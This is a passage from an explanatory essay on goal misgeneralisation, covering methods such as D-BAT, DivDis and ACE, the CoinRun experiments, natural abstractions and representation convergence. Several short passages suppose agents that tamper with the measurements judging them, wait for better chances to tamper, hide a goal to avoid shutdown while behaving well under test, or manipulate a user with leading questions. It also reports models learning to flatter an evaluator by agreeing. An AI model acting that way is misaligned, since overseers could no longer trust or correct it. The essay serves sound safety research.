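The method works best if all the unlabelled pictures are conflict cases. Suppose the ordinary model has learned the background. It calls a cow on sand a camel and a camel on grass a cow, so a model that contradicts it on both must go by the animal. The AND and OR functions would each contradict it on only one of the two. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a result of this form for two binary features, assuming the unlabelled data contain only conflict cases. If such cases are rare, D-BAT also pushes the new model to disagree about cows on grass.

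Pagliardini and colleagues tested models on pictures that joined a digit to a photograph of a car or truck, measuring how well they recognised the vehicle when the digit was random. Ordinary training scored 50.0%, the same as guessing, and the better of two D-BAT models scored 73.3%. When D-BAT trained its models to disagree about unlabelled photographs of frogs, cats and other things instead of vehicles, it reached only 58.0%.

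### HappyFaces

Conflict cases will often be rare when a system first encounters new conditions. Aligned AI's *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* tests whether algorithms can work when such cases are rare. Its HappyFaces pictures show a face with a word written across it. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always have the word "HAPPY" and the others "SAD". The unlabelled pictures also include conflict cases, in which a smiling face is marked "SAD" or an unsmiling one "HAPPY". An algorithm has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word.

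The right classifier depends on whether the developer wants to recognise emotions or to read text, and the labelled pictures are compatible with both aims. The algorithm is supposed to find both classifiers and then let the developer choose between them.

The benchmark scores a method on the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers are more than 90% accurate, and on its average performance for mix rates from 0% to 30%. The test pictures contain all four combinations in equal numbers, so a classifier that gets the familiar combinations right and guesses on the others scores 75%. Aligned AI reported that its own method scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 90.3% over the whole range.

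A reader objected that this is a clustering problem. An algorithm could sort the unlabelled pictures into four groups, find the two that also occur among the labelled pictures, and assign the other two to opposite classes in both possible ways. That would produce both classifiers without any notion of extending a goal. The objection is fair, but the algorithm would have to find the groups that matter to people, and it could instead sort the same faces by lighting or age.

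The reader's method also shows that limiting the hypotheses to two is arbitrary. It assigns the two unfamiliar groups to opposite classes, but both groups could belong to the same class, as they do under the AND and OR rules for cows and camels.

Aligned AI distinguishes its procedure from a system that notices an unfamiliar picture and asks for its label. In Aligned AI's procedure, if a person says that a smiling face marked "SAD" counts as happy, the answer rules out the hypothesis that the text determines the label, so the system can also label the other pictures in which the face and text disagree. This saves the person time, but it depends on having the right hypotheses. If the person was counting a picture as happy when it had either a smile or the word "HAPPY", the system would wrongly label unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY" as sad.

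### ACE

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent method, which encourages the heads to disagree only where they already disagree most. It does not assume that conflict cases are common, and the developer supplies a lower bound on the mix rate rather than a particular value.

ACE is short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. Training with two heads repeats these steps:

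1. Take a batch of labelled pictures and a batch of unlabelled ones.
2. For each unlabelled picture, multiply the heads' probabilities to get the chance that head 1 says "camel" and head 2 says "cow". Do the same for the reverse.
3. For each of these two kinds of disagreement, select the k pictures where it is most likely.
4. Adjust the network so that both heads fit the labelled pictures and disagree more confidently on the selected ones.

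With 64 unlabelled pictures and a lower bound of 10%, split equally between the two kinds of disagreement, k is 3 for each kind. The other 58 pictures have no effect on that step.

Let A be the k pictures selected for "camel" from head 1 and "cow" from head 2, and B those selected for the reverse. The loss on the unlabelled data is

(1/k) Σ_A [ℓ(camel, f₁) + ℓ(cow, f₂)] + (1/k) Σ_B [ℓ(cow, f₁) + ℓ(camel, f₂)]

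where ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the head gives to the stated answer. In practice the bound starts at zero and rises gradually during training. This matters because the initial differences between the heads may be small and partly accidental, and ACE builds on them.

Daniels and colleagues prove which mix rates let each method give the correct pair of concepts the lowest possible penalty on unlabelled data. DivDis requires one particular mix rate, which is 50% if both concepts are balanced, and D-BAT requires 100%. For ACE, the mix rate for each kind of disagreement must be at least the assumed bound. The table shows how each method penalises the correct pair when the two concepts are balanced and disagree equally often in each direction.

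| Mix rate | DivDis: mutual information | D-BAT: share of unlabelled pictures penalised | ACE with a 10% bound: share of selected pictures penalised | ACE with a 50% bound: share of selected pictures penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| 25% | 0.13 | 75% | 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The method has to penalize the wrong pairs as well as give the correct pair zero penalty. Ordinary training gives the correct pair the lowest possible loss, but it gives the same loss to two copies of the background classifier. A low bound penalizes wrong pairs less effectively when conflict cases are common.

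The experimental results are consistent with the proofs. Daniels and colleagues tested the methods on six image or text datasets at mix rates from 10% to 100%, with three seeds each. ACE with a bound of 10% did best at a mix rate of 10% and got worse as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it beat the other methods at mix rates of 50% and above but did poorly below that. DivDis peaked at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%. ACE is therefore more flexible, but no single setting was best at every mix rate.

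A developer who doesn't know the mix rate can try several bounds and measure the loss on held-out data, which should rise once the bound exceeds the true mix rate. This worked very well on artificial pictures and moderately well on more realistic ones. But Daniels and colleagues chose the threshold for a significant rise, which they describe as ad hoc, after seeing test results.

They also tested whether ACE still works if a few labelled pictures contradict the correlation. On the ordinary version of the bird pictures, where the background usually but not always matches the bird, ACE with a bound of 50% scored 70.9% on the hardest combination, against 67.7% for DivDis and 51.1% for ordinary training. The DivDis results varied by about eight points between runs, so the gap between it and ACE could be chance. ACE was clearly better at finding the alternative hypothesis, with 90.7% accuracy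 on the background against 72.9% for DivDis.

### Detecting tampered measurements

In an application closer to AI safety, people judge an agent's work by automatic measurements, such as sensor readings. The agent may achieve a good outcome, or it may tamper with the measurements to fake one. Trusted data contains no tampering, so "the outcome is good" and "the measurements look good" are completely correlated there. The task is to tell real successes from faked ones on untrusted data.

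Daniels and colleagues used ACE with a bound of 10% on two benchmarks, with language models of 350 million and about a billion weights. They changed the method to train the heads to disagree in only one direction, where the measurements look good but the outcome is bad. The hypotheses cannot disagree in the other direction, because the agent has no reason to tamper if the outcome is good.

ACE beat DivDis on both benchmarks. On one it came within one percentage point of the best existing detector, and on the other it was clearly better than simple baselines but not as good as that detector. The best detector learns from cases where some measurements contradict others, which are traces of failed tampering. ACE doesn't use the untrusted measurements, so it might still work against an agent skilled enough never to leave such traces, though these experiments did not include such an agent.

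### Later variations

Other researchers have tried to reduce the need for unlabelled data. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) applies disagreement training to ImageNet without a separate set of shifted images. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a method that trains a network, identifies the main directions in its weights, and trains again while preventing movement along those directions. The new network then has to learn other features. In a difficult test, this method learned complex features that simplicity bias normally hides. Without unlabelled inputs, though, nothing indicates which differences between the networks will matter in use.

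Disagreement between hypotheses can also be useful when nobody intends to choose one. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), researchers trained several heads to give the right answer on clear satellite or aerial images and to disagree on blurred copies. They then treated disagreement on a new image as a warning that the image was unlike the training data. An agent could use such a warning to decide when to stop and ask, even if none of its hypotheses is right.

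### A CoinRun agent with two reward functions

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied ACE to *CoinRun*, the game in which agents had learned to run past the coin. They knew of no earlier work that had used such methods in reinforcement learning. Their agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward. It moved mainly to the right and saved the images from its first 50 steps in each level.

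ACE used these images to produce two hypotheses about the reward. One gave a high score for reaching the end of the level, and the other for getting the coin. A person could tell them apart by looking at one high-scoring image for each. The researchers then trained the agent for 100,000 steps on levels with the coin in varying places, using the chosen hypothesis as its reward. They also trained a "prudent" agent on the average of both hypotheses, without asking anyone to choose between them.

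| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| Reward chosen by a person | 71.7% |

The agents played 50,000 new levels. An agent that simply moves right picks up 55.5% of the coins by accident. The ordinarily trained agent exceeded this baseline by 3.6 percentage points, and the agent with the chosen reward exceeded it by 16.2. Only the agent with the chosen reward turned back for coins it had passed.

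Armstrong and colleagues' subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates their result, since the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. They didn't compare it with an agent that received the true reward in the new levels, so we can't tell how many of those misses came from a wrong reward function and how many from lack of skill. They also give no results for separate seeds. Most of the researchers worked for or with Aligned AI, and the algorithm was proprietary at the time. But the experiment shows that one answer from a person can redirect an agent's behaviour in many situations.

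### What the unlabelled data must contain

All these methods work only if the hypotheses make different predictions on some of the unlabelled data. If every unlabelled cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, the mix rate is zero. The function that classifies by animal and the one that classifies by background then agree on every picture, labelled or not, so no measure of disagreement can separate them.

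Labels would not help if they came from the same conditions as the training data. Some methods compare several labelled environments and look for features that predict the answer equally well in each. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the right features if the environments do not differ in how they affect the misleading ones, so a few varied environments can be more informative than many similar ones.

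Developers also need inputs that differ enough from the training data. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) defines the extrapolation uncertainty of a class of language models as the largest disagreement between any two models in the class that are indistinguishable on the training inputs. This uncertainty never shrinks as the inputs get further from the training data. Two heads may therefore agree on every unlabelled input a developer has collected and still disagree on inputs further away.

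New data can also introduce its own shortcuts. Suppose the labelled pictures are sharp and the unlabelled ones slightly blurred. A D-BAT model can meet its training objective by copying the original model on sharp pictures and contradicting it on blurred ones, without learning anything about animals. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method fails when telling the two collections apart is easier than learning a different feature. ACE has a similar weakness because its heads can learn to disagree based on an unrelated feature.

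### The search for hypotheses has its own bias

Choosing among hypotheses can't help if training hasn't found the right one. Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures made of four smaller images, each completely correlated with the label. With four heads, the best head for each image was 99.4% accurate on handwritten digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on photographs of vehicles and other things. Guessing would give 50%. A developer who wanted a classifier that used the photographs would have had no good head to choose, however many labels were available.

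Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that diversity alone guarantees very little, even with more heads. For example, suppose there are four conflict cases and the right answer to each is "cow". Six hypotheses each say "cow" for a different pair of cases and "camel" for the other two, and a seventh says "camel" for all four. Any two of these hypotheses disagree on at least two cases, so the set is very diverse, but none is right on more than two, which is no better than guessing. For larger numbers of cases n, the proof gives a similar set of 2n − 1 hypotheses.

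Two heads often do find a useful hypothesis in practice, so something other than diversity must be guiding them. Benoit and colleagues found that it was largely inductive bias. They tested DivDis and D-BAT with various architectures and pretraining methods, using the best hypothesis found in each case. Replacing the best choice of network with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best network differed between image datasets, and ImageNet scores poorly predicted which network would do best. Increasing the number of hypotheses from two to five made no meaningful difference.

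In another experiment they used the same labelled pictures throughout and varied the unlabelled pictures and the architecture. The labelled pictures fitted the true rule and two misleading ones. One misleading rule was easier for a simple network to learn, and the other was easier for ResNet18, a convolutional network. They trained D-BAT with each architecture on two sets of unlabelled pictures.

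| Unlabelled pictures | Simple network | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Always contradict the simple network's preferred rule | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| Always contradict ResNet18's preferred rule | 55.4% | 77.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. D-BAT worked when the unlabelled pictures contradicted what the original model had learned, which its inductive bias had determined. A developer would therefore have to know something about a network's bias to choose the data meant to correct it.

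This applies to ACE too. Making the heads more confident pushes the boundary between classes towards regions with few examples, so ACE tends to find concepts that divide the inputs into distinct clusters. Daniels and colleagues assume that human concepts usually do this. The assumption is plausible for cows and camels, but less so for fairness or consent, where many cases are borderline. If it is wrong, ACE may find several hypotheses that divide the inputs cleanly but miss the one that people meant.

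Inductive bias still has a role in premise 3 of the argument for arbitrariness, but these results change that role. In ordinary training, inductive bias determines which one of the hypotheses that fit the training data the network learns. With several heads, it determines a few candidates, and information about the intended goal then determines which of them is selected. The final choice is not arbitrary if the candidates include a good one.

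### When the hypotheses are goals

Choosing the right hypothesis is enough for a classifier, because the chosen head is the classifier that developers will use, but it is not enough for an agent. The original coin agents had the right reward throughout their training, but the coin was at the end of every training level. Further training on levels where the coin was elsewhere helped Armstrong and colleagues' agent, using a reward function that gave roughly the right score on those levels.

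Minimax regret training also needs a correct reward on the levels where the goals conflict. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest, as future work, treating the true goal as underspecified on those levels. The missing reward could then come from forming several reward hypotheses and asking a person to choose among them. An agent could also act cautiously until the question is answered, as the prudent agent did by pursuing both goals.

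Averaging is a crude form of caution. Suppose an agent in a similar game can collect a coin and then reach the end, and each is worth one point under its own hypothesis. If an agent that goes for the coin has a probability p of being killed before reaching it, then collecting the coin and finishing the level gives an average reward of 1 − p, while going straight to the end gives 0.5. The agent will leave the coin whenever p is above one half, even if the coin was all that its developers wanted. When two goals require opposite actions, averaging favours the one with more reward at stake, which need not be the intended one.

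A capable agent is also more likely to expose errors in a learned reward function than ordinary pictures are to expose errors in a classifier. If a head labels an odd shadow as a cow, the error affects only pictures that contain such a shadow. But if a reward function treats something else as a coin, training will push the agent to seek that thing out, and a more capable agent will be better at finding it. Choosing the right hypothesis on 50 levels therefore doesn't guarantee that it will remain accurate where the agent looks for reward.

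Unlabelled data is also harder to collect for an agent than for an image classifier. Pictures of cows on beaches already exist, but an agent sees only the situations that it or someone else brings about. Some important situations may be too dangerous to create. An agent that hid a different goal to avoid shutdown, as in Shah and colleagues' extreme case, would behave as intended whenever it recognised a test. In those tests the mix rate would be zero, and the unlabelled data would not separate the hypotheses.

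Detecting tampering is in some ways easier, because ACE trains a detector to watch the agent without trying to change the agent's goal. The detector can be useful even if nobody knows what that goal is. But its unlabelled data must still include examples of tampering, and an agent that waited for a better opportunity to tamper would supply none.

Finally, a person has to understand the question. Two images were enough to distinguish a coin from a wall, but few goals differ in a way that a single image can show. Hypotheses that people can read may help. *GEAR* (2025) evaluates sets of explicit hypotheses proposed by language models, and counts two as distinct if their predictions differ on some input. Each such input is a possible question. However, the method can only make progress if someone knows the answer, and some conflict cases may have no right answer.

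## Whether selection by inductive bias makes a goal arbitrary

When nobody chooses among the hypotheses that fit the training data, inductive bias often determines which goal a system pursues in a new situation. People who call such a goal arbitrary may have any of four complaints in mind:

- Chance settled the goal, so another seed would have given a different one.
- The developers could not have predicted it.
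- It depended on irrelevant factors.
- The process that selected it was insensitive to what makes an extension right, so it would have returned the same goal even if another had been right.

### How the four complaints come apart

The linear model for cows and camels shows that a result can depend on an irrelevant factor without depending on chance. If a developer records the animal feature in small enough units, every seed with small starting weights produces a classifier that relies on that feature. Anyone who knows the formula can predict this, but the units have nothing to do with what the label "cow" was meant to track.

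A goal can be unpredictable without being arbitrary in any other way. Suppose developers send out a classifier with two heads and let each customer choose between them by labelling a picture of a cow on sand. The developers can't predict which head a customer will choose, but the choice depends on what the customer wants, as it should.

A training process can be insensitive to the intended goal even when the other complaints don't apply. A process might always go by the animal's shape, whatever the seed, the units or the background, and its developers might know this. A farmer who wanted a grass detector and supplied the usual pictures would still get a cow detector. Chance can also affect a process that is sensitive. If a process returned the intended goal for nine seeds in ten, whichever goal that was, only its failures would be due to luck.

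The argument that the goal is arbitrary depends on the selection process being insensitive to which extension is right. It doesn't depend on chance, because premise 3 already attributes the choice to inductive bias. Nor does it depend on unpredictability, which is a limit on the developers' knowledge that research could remove without changing any network. An irrelevant factor does harm only when it leads the process away from the right extension.

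Even insensitivity is not quite enough, because the process that goes by shape would still work for most people who label pictures "cow". Premise 4 therefore has to be that the bias has no general tendency to match what people mean. Developers sometimes create such a tendency on purpose, as with the midtraining documents in the cheese experiment. It is less clear whether biases that nobody engineered also have one.

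### Natural abstractions

They might, if the world pushes all capable learners towards the same concepts. Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, divides this idea into three claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
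- Convergence: a wide variety of learners arrive at approximately the same summaries.

When balls bounce in a sealed box without losing energy, chaos soon makes each ball's position and velocity unpredictable, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. Those three numbers are all that anyone can usefully know about the balls from earlier measurements. If everyday objects are like this, a network would probably form the concept of a cow without any labels, and a label could easily attach to it. But Wentworth treats the hypothesis as mainly empirical, and wrote that even the tools for testing it did not yet exist.

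A reader's comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. In the stronger version, human concepts are the only natural ones. This would make alignment much easier, but the commenter thinks the existence of competing schools in science counts against it. In the weaker version, human concepts are among many useful ones, and developers could still collect many useful concepts and look for the human ones.

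Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept is certain to carry over from one agent to another. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different hidden variables. Alice's variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

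Mediation means that Λ accounts for everything the two observations have in common. Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. For example, Λ could be the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Two distant portions of the gas have the same temperature, and once we know it, we learn nothing more about one portion from the detailed state of the other.

Bob can choose any variable that satisfies mediation. The theorem is that Λ is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's variable if and only if Λ is a natural latent. If Λ is redundant, it is part of what the observations have in common, and Bob's variable must capture everything they have in common. Conversely, Bob could choose X₁ or X₂, since each trivially satisfies mediation, and Λ is a function of each only if it is redundant.

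The theorem also holds approximately when its conditions are approximately met. But natural latents don't always exist. For example, the bias of a coin accounts for everything that two batches of flips have in common, but it can't be determined exactly from either batch.

### Whether networks are converging

Other researchers have looked for convergence in actual networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network represents each input as a list of numbers, so we can ask which inputs it places close together. For each of n inputs, let Nᵢ be its k nearest neighbours in one network and Mᵢ its k nearest neighbours in another. The networks' similarity is the average share of neighbours they have in common:

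(1/n) Σᵢ |Nᵢ ∩ Mᵢ| / k

Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more similar to one another. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of captions matched a vision model's arrangement of the corresponding pictures.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons for this. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for only a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and simplicity bias steers networks away from needlessly complicated ones. If Huh and colleagues are right, inductive bias helps networks model the world correctly, which is some evidence against premise 4.

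However, the similarity between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of 1, which means that the models shared between one and two of each input's ten nearest neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise. They also expect convergence only in systems trained for many tasks, and say that a specialised system may do better with shortcuts. The coin agents were specialised in this sense. Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument also assumes that each kind of observation captures everything about the underlying events, but it is hard to see how a picture could convey a belief in free speech. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic interpretation as unmotivated.

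Some of the apparent convergence was an effect of size. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that many similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions in a representation, even for unrelated data. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs and so more chances of a high score. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture and measured how high the scores rose by chance. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and one common measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances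 between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that this agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers connected all the inputs into a tree with the shortest possible total link length, then counted the links that two models shared. More capable models generally shared more links, even after the correction for chance. The trend flattened when the shared links also had to be similar in length.

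Language models may be less alike in what they do with their inputs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that their similarity is concentrated in early processing and is greatest on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones (similarity of 0.864 against 0.612), so part of the similarity comes from their common architecture rather than from what they learned about the world. Goals concern actions, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that convergence is largely unexplored in models that predict the effects of actions.

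### Two real features and one label

Even if every capable network represented the world in the same way, a network might not apply a label to new cases as its developers intended. A network that learned the label "cow" from photos of cows on grass could apply it to grass, because cows and grass are both real and a bias towards real structure doesn't favour either.

To apply Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, let X₁ and X₂ be two photographs of the same animal in the same place, and suppose that animals and backgrounds vary independently. Either photograph reveals both the animal and the background, so the animal and the background are both redundant, and any variable that satisfies mediation must determine both. The theorem therefore guarantees that Alice and Bob can distinguish cows from camels and grass from sand. But this doesn't help them work out whether the label "cow" referred to the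 animal or the grass in a set of pictures where every cow stood on grass.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a similar objection to the Platonic hypothesis, using a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs when someone sees a dog, and sometimes when they see a horse in poor light. It may represent dogs and occasionally be mistaken, or it may represent "dog or badly lit horse" and never be mistaken. Its causes are the same under both interpretations. Landau and Keren conclude that similarity between networks does not show what the networks represent.

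They suggest looking at function instead. On some theories, what a state represents depends on its function, which it can acquire through evolution or, as the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues, through learning from success and failure. This helps with the badly lit horse, because mistaking a horse for a dog presumably never contributed to success. But when two features are completely correlated, function can't settle which one is represented. The coin agent succeeded in training by reaching the coin and the end of the level together, so its history of success supports either one as its goal.

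A tendency to track real structure counts against some hypotheses, such as the rule that outputs "cow" when an odd number of features is present. Premise 4 is therefore too strong if it covers every function that fits the data, but it is much more plausible if it covers only those that track something real.

### Whether the intended goal is the simplest fit

Simplicity might favour the intended goal when the feedback covers many different situations. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) describe a hope that feedback matches what people want so closely that the simplest way to fit it is to do what they want. A network with a simplicity bias would then ignore scattered errors in the feedback. In support, they cite experiments by Burns and colleagues in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers avoided some of the weaker model's mistakes. The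 strong model got more answers right if it first had unsupervised training related to the task, which may have made the relevant concepts more prominent.

But errors can be simple too. If people tend to reward agreement, "agree with the user" will fit much of their feedback, and it is simpler than "agree when the user is right". Harris and colleagues created such a case with one-digit sums. A user proposed an answer, and the model had to judge whether it was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, and accepting it earned s, which varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If all values of s in this range were equally likely, a model that always agreed would earn as much on average as one that did the sums, before some adjustments to the reward. The trained models were right 51.5% of the time.

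In other runs, each prompt also described how suggestible the evaluator was, so the model could learn when agreement was rewarded. The researchers then tested these models with a description of an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a stricter evaluator than any described in training. Average accuracy rose to 73.8%, but only six of the nine seeds learned to follow the description properly. What the developers asked for therefore affected these models' behaviour, but chance still affected whether a given run succeeded.

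Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers behind ACE, describes a more modest hope in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview. He imagines an AI system trained on videos of happy people. The goal of producing such videos fits the training best, but the goal of making actual people happy is not far behind. A system with a good model of the world would find that goal fairly simple, and far simpler than one about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Armstrong calls this a strong belief that he has not proved. If he is right, inductive bias doesn't have to rank the intended goal first, only high enough for a method such as ACE to find it.

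### Whether people do any better

People also rely on inductive bias to extend concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly narrowed down what it might refer to before they hear it. If selection by bias made goals arbitrary, human goals would seem to be arbitrary too. Goodman, Kripke and the philosopher David Lewis each proposed something that might keep human concepts from being arbitrary, and the same might be true of a network's concepts.

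Goodman proposed that we are entitled to go on using "green" because it is entrenched, meaning that people have often used it to make predictions and have hardly ever used "grue". But in a community that had always predicted with "grue", the same rule would favour "grue". Entrenchment therefore justifies human goals only relative to human habits. This may be enough when one person instructs another, because what the first person meant depends on the same habits. A language model can pick up these habits, since "green" is just as entrenched in the text it learns from, but the coin agents had no such text. In any case, entrenchment gives no reason to choose between cows and grass, because both concepts are thoroughly entrenched.

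Lewis held instead that the world helps settle what a word means. In his view, some properties are more natural than others because the things that have them genuinely resemble each other. When two interpretations fit the use of a word equally well, the more natural one is correct. Green things resemble each other more than grue things do, so "green" means green rather than grue. On this view, human goals that concern natural properties would not be arbitrary. Neither would a network's goals if its bias favoured those properties, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

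However, people care about many things that are not especially natural. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives the example of a pawn in chess, a concept that nobody would have without the game. Ownership and consent seem closer to that than to a natural concept like the electron. A learner that strongly favoured natural properties might extend such concepts worse than people do, because it would replace those concepts with neater ones.

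Kripke found a different answer in Wittgenstein, which was to stop looking for a fact about the individual speaker. On this view, we may say that someone means addition by "plus" if their answers agree with the community's in enough cases, and the community corrects them when they go wrong. This explains when we may say what someone means, but it doesn't define the right sum. It works because people who agree on small sums almost always agree on larger ones, so we can trust a new member before they have faced every case.

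A network could qualify by the same test, but its agreement on familiar cases is weaker evidence. The 100 copies of BERT gave mostly the same answers on familiar sentence pairs but differed widely on sentences with subject and object swapped. People should therefore check a network on more conflict cases before trusting it as they would a person.

The comparison with people shows that a goal isn't arbitrary just because an inductive bias selected it. A network's goals could still be arbitrary, though, because human extensions succeed largely through biases that people share. Someone who asks for "the stars" can expect another person to go by shape, but the fully connected network went by position. How far premise 4 is true of a system therefore depends on how closely its bias resembles ours, and training on human text probably increases the resemblance.

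Current human agreement isn't always the right standard either. One of Armstrong's favourite examples of a successful extension is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He says the result seems to contradict what the people who wrote the phrase intended.

### When "mass" splits in two

The discussion has so far assumed that there is a right extension for a bias to match or miss, but sometimes there may be none. In Newtonian physics, the mass of a body is the same for every observer, and it gives the body's momentum when multiplied by its velocity. In relativity no single quantity does both. Proper mass, m₀, is the same for every observer. The quantity that gives momentum is relativistic mass,

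m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

where v is the speed of the body and c is the speed of light. For an airliner flying at 250 metres per second, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion. At 60% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is 25% greater. In Newtonian physicists' experience the two quantities were almost completely correlated.

In *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference*, Hartry Field (1973) used this example to argue that there may be no fact about which quantity a Newtonian physicist meant by "mass". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his view was that the word partially referred to both. On Field's account, a Newtonian's statement about mass is true if it holds for both quantities and false if it holds for neither. If it holds for only one, it is neither true nor false.

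The same can happen to a goal. Suppose a customer who knows only Newtonian physics asks an agent to accelerate a one-kilogram probe as much as possible, and an old safety rule requires every probe's mass to stay below 1.1 kilograms. If the rule concerns proper mass, the agent can keep accelerating the probe indefinitely. If it concerns relativistic mass, the agent must stop accelerating it at about 42% of the speed of light.

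If no fact made either reading right, the agent's bias had no such fact to respond to, so premise 4 does not apply. The agent's choice would then be arbitrary only in the way that driving on the left is. The customer could still complain that she should have been the one to choose.

Armstrong thinks concepts differ in how many successors they have after such a change. AXRP's interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked whether physicists could have adapted energy and inertial mass to relativity in many ways, and Armstrong answered, "No, not really." Field's example suggests otherwise for mass. Armstrong allows that physics may look tidier than it was because physicists discarded other options. He says the everyday concept of temperature has at least two successors, one in thermodynamics and the other in the study of how hot things feel. The ancient Greek concepts of air and fire have no real successor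 in physics, although the prediction that a stone will sink in a pond still holds.

With goals, whether a concept has been extended well is itself a value judgement, and Armstrong points out that the values behind that judgement also have to be extended to the new situation. Human rights have been fairly easy to extend because there is a clear gap between human beings and other animals. If large numbers of Neanderthals were still alive, it would be less clear what the concept required.

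### Whether an answer reports a goal or settles one

Suppose the agent explains the two kinds of mass to the customer, and she replies that the safety rule concerns relativistic mass. She may be reporting something that was already true of the rule, because its purpose can settle which kind of mass it concerns even if the word "mass" does not. If the purpose was to limit the damage in a collision, momentum matters, and relativistic mass is the better reading even though nobody involved had heard of it.

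Independent evidence can support such a report. Filan asks how a system could rule out that someone wants a high bank balance only until the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length, and a low one afterwards. Armstrong replies that a real preference like this should leave traces in what the person says and does beforehand. Without such traces, we should ignore the possibility, just as we ignore "grue" when we make predictions. Similarly, if the customer's answer fits her other decisions, and she gives the same answer however the agent words the question, she is probably reporting a goal she already had.

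But reasons can be indeterminate too. Perhaps the people who wrote the rule wanted to limit both collision damage and the amount of material in a probe, and never had to choose between them. The customer's answer might then depend on which kind of mass the agent describes first. She was always disposed to say "relativistic" in reply to one wording and "proper" in reply to another, and no single goal underlies both dispositions. Her answer is therefore a decision, and the rule has no definite meaning for fast probes until she makes it.

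The experiments with trained agents seem to include both kinds of case. Developers who attach a reward to a coin could report that they already wanted the agent to get the coin. In the maze with a yellow gem and a red line, developers who had never considered whether they wanted lines or yellow things would have to decide.

Whether an answer is a report or a decision affects how developers should use it. A report can be mistaken, so it makes sense to collect several and check them against each other. Lee and colleagues' formula for the number of labels treats answers as reports, since it is meant to find the head with the lowest error rate. If people are making decisions, there is no error rate to estimate. Disagreement then shows only that they would decide differently, and the developers have to settle whose decision counts.

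Whether a customer already had a goal also affects what is wrong with asking her a leading question. Suppose an agent words its question to get the answer that is easiest to act on. If she already had a goal, the agent may have caused her to misreport it. If she had none, her answer isn't mistaken, and an objection to the agent's conduct has to rest on something else, such as her right to decide without manipulation.

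Armstrong regards asking people as a stopgap for current systems. One alternative he suggests is that a system could pursue a cautious mixture of the possible extensions. The system then doesn't have to choose between them when they are compatible. Few people could say how many lives the Mona Lisa is worth, but most answers they might give would rule out both a world without art and a world without people.

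Caution doesn't help when one extension is the reverse of another, as with the high and low bank balances. Armstrong suggests that such odd extensions would tend to cancel out, since for every one that reverses a preference, another doubles it. Filan objects that the average of a preference and its reverse is no preference. In reply, Armstrong appeals to a prior that favours simple extensions, and to people's views about how their own preferences should behave. A system that mixes hypotheses therefore still needs an inductive bias to weight them.
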